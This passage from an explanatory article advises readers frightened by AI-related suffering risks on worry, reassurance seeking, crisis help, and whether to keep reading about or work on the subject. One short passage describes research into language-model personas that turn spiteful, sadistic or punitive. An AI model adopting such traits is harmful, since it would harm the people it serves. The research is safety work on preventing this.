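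They also cite a meta-analysis in young people, in which treatments that tried to change the process of repetitive thinking had an effect size of 0.85, while those that tried to change the content of the thoughts had an effect size of only 0.13. If the same is true of anxiety about s-risks, learning to leave the question alone should help far more than finding a better answer to it. That would support Raemon's advice, though a course of therapy is very different from a forum comment.

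Other results are less encouraging. *Worry and rumination as a transdiagnostic target in young people* reports effect sizes of only about 0.3 on worry and on rumination. In *Treatment of worry and comorbid symptoms within depression, anxiety, and insomnia*, a trial of 73 people, group therapy focused on rumination improved sleep but made no significant difference to repetitive thinking or anxiety. Someone who gets little from one course of therapy may still do better with a different method or therapist.

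### "Try not to think about it"

Raemon says that trying not to think about acausal extortion is sometimes the best option, but acknowledges that this is hard to do. Many people believe that trying to avoid a thought must backfire. The International OCD Foundation says that the more you tell yourself not to think something, the more you think it.

The belief that suppressing a thought makes it come back more often owes a lot to experiments in which psychologists asked people not to think about a white bear. Once they could think about anything again, they often reported more thoughts of the bear than people who had never tried to suppress it. Niczyporuk reviews the evidence and finds it weak. In one meta-analysis, the effect went the other way in 46% of cases, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for bias from small studies. People usually do have a thought less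 often while they are suppressing it, unless they are also doing something mentally demanding.

In another kind of experiment, participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to keep the second out of mind. Healthy people later remember the suppressed words less well than words they weren't prompted with, but the combined results for people with mental health problems or milder symptoms showed no significant effect. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson trained people to suppress their own fears. More intense fears lost more of their vividness. Three months later, the suppressed fears showed no sign of rebounding, but they were no more faded than the others.

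Putting the thought aside is worth trying and is unlikely to do the harm people expect, but it may work least well for the most distressed people, who may find it easier to stop researching than to stop the thought from appearing. One way to put it aside is to postpone worry to a set time and place. When the thought comes up, the person leaves it until then, without trying to answer it or make sure it never returns.

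### How friends and chatbots can help

Even if reassurance feeds the loop, friends may not help by simply refusing to give it. All the patients Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed typically became more fearful when they couldn't get reassurance, and some with OCD felt angry or abandoned. Most kept asking or found somebody else to ask.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest helping people to seek support instead, meaning encouragement or help in coping with the distress. The OCD patients who had sought support found it helpful and said that others gave it happily. Seven of the ten patients with health anxiety couldn't recall seeking support for their anxiety, so it may not occur to a frightened person to ask. A friend could say, "I can see how scared you are. I don't want to go through the argument again, but I'll stay with you."

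Using a chatbot takes some care because it is available at any hour and will answer the same question repeatedly. Sheppard Pratt suggests that people with OCD tell a chatbot about their diagnosis and ask it to give less reassurance. A chatbot can also explain how exposure works or make a worksheet for recording practice. A person who has asked it ten times whether they are safe should probably close it and call someone.

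### Suicidal thoughts and where to get help

Some posts about s-risks mention suicidal thoughts, and the people who replied argued against suicide. One told the writer it would be a huge mistake, urged them to talk to other people as well, and offered to speak by phone the next day. Another said the ordinary reasons for staying alive still applied, including the wellbeing of the people around the writer.

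The offer of a call was kind and may have mattered a great deal, but the person who made it was about to go camping and would be mostly out of contact. A forum can't provide reliable help in a crisis. Discussions there also tend to become debates, and nobody's safety should depend on the outcome of an argument about AI. Someone who is thinking about suicide doesn't need to settle any question about s-risks before getting help, or explain the subject to whoever answers the phone.

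The Jed Foundation's *How to Cope With Safety Threats in Your Community or the World* lists signs that distress needs attention: it feels too intense or unbearable, lasts longer than a couple of weeks, gets worse, or makes it hard to carry on with usual activities. Standard advice for anyone having suicidal thoughts is to tell somebody right away, avoid being alone, and move away from anything they might use to hurt themselves.

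Friends and relatives should ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. Asking doesn't put the idea into someone's head. They should listen without debating, stay with the person or on the phone, help put anything dangerous out of reach, and help the person contact a crisis line or a doctor. They should also check in over the following days. If the person is in immediate danger, friends and relatives should call emergency services (911 in the United States and Canada, 999 in the UK and Ireland).

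- **United States:** call, text or chat with 988, or text HOME to 741741 to reach the Crisis Text Line.
- **Canada:** call or text 988.
- **UK and Ireland:** call Samaritans free on 116 123.
- **Other countries:** Find A Helpline lists local services.

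## Deciding whether to read about s-risks, work on them or leave them alone

Someone whose fear has eased, or who was never badly frightened, still has to decide what to do about s-risks. They can stop reading about them, keep reading within limits, or work on reducing them. People have chosen each of these options and explained why, and none of the choices has to be permanent.

### Stopping

The person who advised the 2020 asker on LessWrong to give up philosophy and futurism had been frightened by similar ideas in 2013 and had mostly got over it. They argued that the asker couldn't know how the distant future would turn out, let alone change it, and that being upset didn't make it any better. They thought it made more sense for the asker to improve the parts of the world they could affect. They added that anyone so frightened was unsuited to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems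 pursue the goals people intend.

The advice to stop suited the asker, who had never wanted to get involved. It's harder to follow for someone who keeps hearing about AI at work or from friends, but they may still be able to avoid part of the subject. One parent who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how best to help others, has done roughly this. They want to understand how AI might go wrong and how likely each outcome is, and they read a detailed forecast that left them in tears. But they have hardly looked at s-risks, because they find the thought of their son suffering intolerable.

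A commenter under *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* avoids the subject of s-risks because of past psychological trauma related to pain. Thinking about it for long scares them, and they suspect they couldn't do so clearly. They called this a flaw, which seems too harsh, since surgeons generally avoid operating on relatives for much the same reason and aren't faulted for it.

### Whether looking away is wrong

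Some people feel that if they stop thinking about a terrible risk, they are abandoning its victims. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* describes how its author used to hope, against all reason, that refusing to live a normal life was a way of fighting the threat, but it wasn't. Worse, people around the author mistook urgency for seriousness and kept pulling the author back into it. The urgency also made people switch between short-term projects instead of sticking to a useful plan.

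The parent on the Effective Altruism Forum finds it helpful when friends remind them that their duty is to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness. This seems right, because a reader's dread does nothing for future victims, and someone with a duty to help can fulfil it by working on malaria or factory farming, or by looking after a person who needs care.

The opposite worry is that people who could help with a neglected problem will stay away from it. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* guesses that about a tenth as many people work on s-risks from AI as on alignment. The commenter with past trauma wouldn't be surprised if a few alignment researchers avoided the subject for similar reasons. That would matter if, as a former CLR researcher has argued, alignment researchers are the people best placed to reduce these risks. The work often depends on understanding how AI systems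 are built and trained, and the people who took up s-risks early did so because of their values, not because they had those skills.

So the objection is strong, but only for a small number of people. Being frightened of a problem doesn't give anybody the skills to solve it, and someone who does have the skills can return to it when they are well. Another commenter under the same post thought its author would get further by recommending something specific to do next week than by asking why readers weren't obsessing over the topic. A reader who feels guilty about looking away could ask what they would otherwise do next week, because if there is nothing, looking away doesn't harm the victims.

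### Staying informed within limits

People who don't work on AI may still want to keep up with it because they vote on it, make career plans around it, or just find it interesting. But very little about s-risks changes from day to day, so someone who reads a research update twice a year will miss almost nothing by ignoring the forum threads in between.

Rodriguez (2026), an interviewer for the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed this kind of monitoring with Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking. Greenberg argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and that staying on alert for months harms their health and judgement. People often open social media to unwind and end up reading stressful news about AI. He suggests replacing the scrolling with something else that helps them unwind and that they will be glad they did, such as taking a walk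 or calling a friend. Replacing it with work tends to fail because they still haven't rested.

He also asked her to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt. Rodriguez had been inclined to think that intense fear was proportionate to the risk, but she realised at once that she would turn the dial a long way down, though not to zero. The exercise is useful because people can do it without deciding that the danger is small.

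People who set limits need to check whether they are working. A therapist who works with people in these fields suggests that they list their early signs of trouble, such as becoming irritable or avoiding friends, and look at the list once a week or once a month. Limits only work for people who can keep to them, however. Someone caught in the loop of searching and brief relief may find it easier to take a complete break than to stop after 20 minutes of reading.

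### Yudkowsky's methods and the replies

People who keep reading about s-risks also have to cope with what they learn. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky explained how he copes with his belief that AI will probably destroy the world. He wrote it at Raemon's request and warned repeatedly that it probably wouldn't help anyone else.

He gives three methods. First, as a fiction writer, he finds the character who goes mad as the world ends a boring cliché, and he declines to become one. Second, he reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him, so his feelings about it aren't the important part of the story. Third, he decides to stay sane, which in practice means refusing to plan on falling apart. He thinks that people who keep telling themselves a breakdown would be natural can end up acting out that expectation. He distinguishes this decision from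 lying to himself about what is likely to happen. He also accepts that some problems are medical and that medication may fix them better than clear thinking can.

Raemon said he had caught himself becoming melodramatic about extinction and that versions of this advice had helped him stop. Another commenter had once asked a friend with an eating disorder whether she had considered not having it. She hadn't, and two weeks later she thanked the commenter for helping cure her. The commenter still expected such advice to be deeply unhelpful to more than 95% of people in her position.

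One AI safety researcher replied to Yudkowsky's essay that he had no plans to go insane but was very anxious about everyone dying. Somebody suggested he take comfort from the possible existence of other universes, or of regions of space too far away to see. He was slightly comforted that some of them might survive, but said this kind of argument wouldn't make him less worried about s-risks, or about being tortured himself. He didn't think the essay addressed his problem either. Another person pointed out, fairly, that Yudkowsky had never claimed it would.

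It isn't surprising that the essay didn't help with this fear. Remembering that the end of the world isn't about you may work well for grief about humanity, but someone who is afraid of being hurt fears something that would happen to them. The clinical psychology student who had recovered from a similar fear recommended self-compassion exercises, partly because these don't assume that the worry is out of proportion to the danger.

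The researcher used to read *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, before bed. His girlfriend suggested that this might be why he was sleeping badly, and when he stopped, he slept fine again. He told another commenter that he hadn't switched to reading it during the day. Giving up one book while continuing to work on AI safety is a smaller change than adopting a new attitude to the apocalypse, and much easier to copy.

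### Working on the problem

Another person who answered the 2020 request had gone through a similar phase. In their experience, people eventually come to terms with the risks and stop being bothered by them, and learning to meditate speeds this up. They had since made reducing extinction risks and s-risks one of their top priorities and were spending a great deal of time and resources on it. So the other replier was too sweeping in saying that frightened people aren't cut out for this work. But this person describes coming to terms with the fear first, and doesn't say how long that took.

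The work itself may be less frightening than people expect. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes two lines of research, which continued in 2026:

- **Model personas:** researchers study when the characters that language models adopt become spiteful, sadistic or punitive, and how to make models reliably avoid such traits.
- **Safe Pareto improvements:** researchers look for changes to how AIs handle disputes that would leave every side at least as well off, such as agreeing beforehand to settle a failed negotiation in a less destructive way.

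Much of the work on s-risks consists of running experiments on language models or analysing bargaining problems, and doesn't require anyone to spend the day picturing the worst outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that its work on personas led to several publications in the first half of the year. It has since narrowed this work to malevolent personas. It also says that a shortage of people is holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements.

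The Center on Long-Term Risk's summer fellowship is the best-defined way to start working on s-risks. Its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* offered fellows eight weeks to work on their own project with an experienced mentor. Of the eight fellows who started in June, six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader strategy. The center's *Summer Research Fellowship* (2025) lists testing one's fit for research among the program's main purposes. The fixed end date also suits someone who isn't sure how the subject will affect them, since leaving after eight weeks doesn't count as giving up.

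Applications have closed for the 2026 fellowship and for a course planned for August on safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts expressions of interest in research roles at any time and offers calls to people who want to discuss how they could contribute. In June it began taking on affiliates, who work independently. Money is scarce too, so some people may do more good by donating.

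### Advice from people in the field

Neither CLR nor the Center for Reducing Suffering, a nonprofit that also works on s-risks, appears to have published guidance for readers frightened by the subject. The existing advice is mostly for people who already want to work on s-risks.

Tobias Baumann, whom the Center for Reducing Suffering describes as a co-founder, wrote the standard introduction to s-risks, *Avoiding the Worst*. The book focuses on s-risks that are realistic and avoidable, which makes it a better guide than a forum thread about the most extreme possibilities. But Baumann says in *New book on s-risks* that he wrote it mainly for effective altruists who already care about the long-term future, and none of its chapter titles mentions distress.

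Teo Ajantaival, who wrote *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) for the Center for Reducing Suffering, discusses pacing in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*. He points out that people are most easily motivated by concrete, measurable goals that they can finish. Reducing s-risks is abstract and endless, and even somebody who does it well may have no visible results. He recommends turning it into smaller, constructive goals, such as learning a skill or building up knowledge. In his view, people who do this patiently aren't failing, even if they feel an urgent need to fix things.

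He also warns against acting too soon, because a badly chosen action could make s-risks more likely. This is a strong argument against taking up the work in a panic. Much of what he thinks would help, such as promoting cooperation and keeping malevolent people out of power, is useful for many other reasons, so someone can work on it for years without reading a description of an s-risk.

Magnus Vinding, who co-founded the organisation in 2020 according to Sentientism's *Magnus Vinding*, has written a book, *Compassionate Purpose*, about living with a concern for extreme suffering. In *New book*, he describes it as a combination of self-help and ethics. Its *Introduction* advises readers to pick one or two areas to improve, take small steps and avoid moral perfectionism. In the first chapter, he acknowledges that people who devote themselves to helping others can neglect themselves and burn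 out, or be overwhelmed by the suffering in the world.

He also cites studies in which people with a stronger sense of purpose report less stress. Some of this evidence is only correlational, and less stressed people may find it easier to have a purpose. The opening chapters give blunt examples of extreme suffering, so a reader who is currently distressed should probably leave the book for later.

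When a reader told Vinding that thinking deeply about suffering was often depressing, he recommended cultivating compassion (the wish for others to be free from suffering) more than empathy (feeling what they feel). That is sensible advice for someone upset on behalf of other beings, but it is less helpful for someone who is afraid for themselves.

### How people who do this kind of work are coping

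Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other large, neglected problems. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in June 2026, Greenberg reported that 54% felt anxious or worried about their work, 59% had some experience of burnout and 68% had trouble switching off. The typical respondent picked six psychological difficulties from a list. More than half said these difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

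Very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Some said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. Taking up the work as a treatment would be a mistake on this evidence, because many of their colleagues had thought about leaving it.

The survey was small. Rodriguez says it had about 80 respondents, and Greenberg says 60 to 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Even in a random sample of 80, a figure near 50% could easily be off by 11 percentage points by chance. The respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The survey would have missed people who had already left because of the strain, while those who were struggling may have been more eager to take part. The reported results also don't separate s-risks from the other problems,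 so they don't show whether working on s-risks is harder than working on, say, pandemics.

### Questions that can help with the choice

One way to decide whether to keep reading about s-risks is to ask whether it changes what you do. It does for a researcher choosing a project or a donor comparing charities. Someone who has read for months and is sleeping worse, but has done nothing differently, can stop without any loss to the world. If they would like to help, they could book a career advice call or learn a relevant skill, neither of which requires reading more about worst-case scenarios.

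People can test whether they are able to stop reading about s-risks by taking two weeks off. If they hardly notice the break, limits on their reading will probably work. If they keep going back to check one more thing, they have reason to take a longer break and perhaps to get help, and it is a poor time to apply for a job that would involve thinking about s-risks all day.

*Am I sleeping, eating, working and seeing people more or less as usual?* Someone who answers no should leave s-risks alone for now and talk to a doctor or therapist. This answer matters more than the others, however important the subject or talented the person. Anyone having suicidal thoughts should contact a crisis line today and leave the question of s-risks until they are safe and well.
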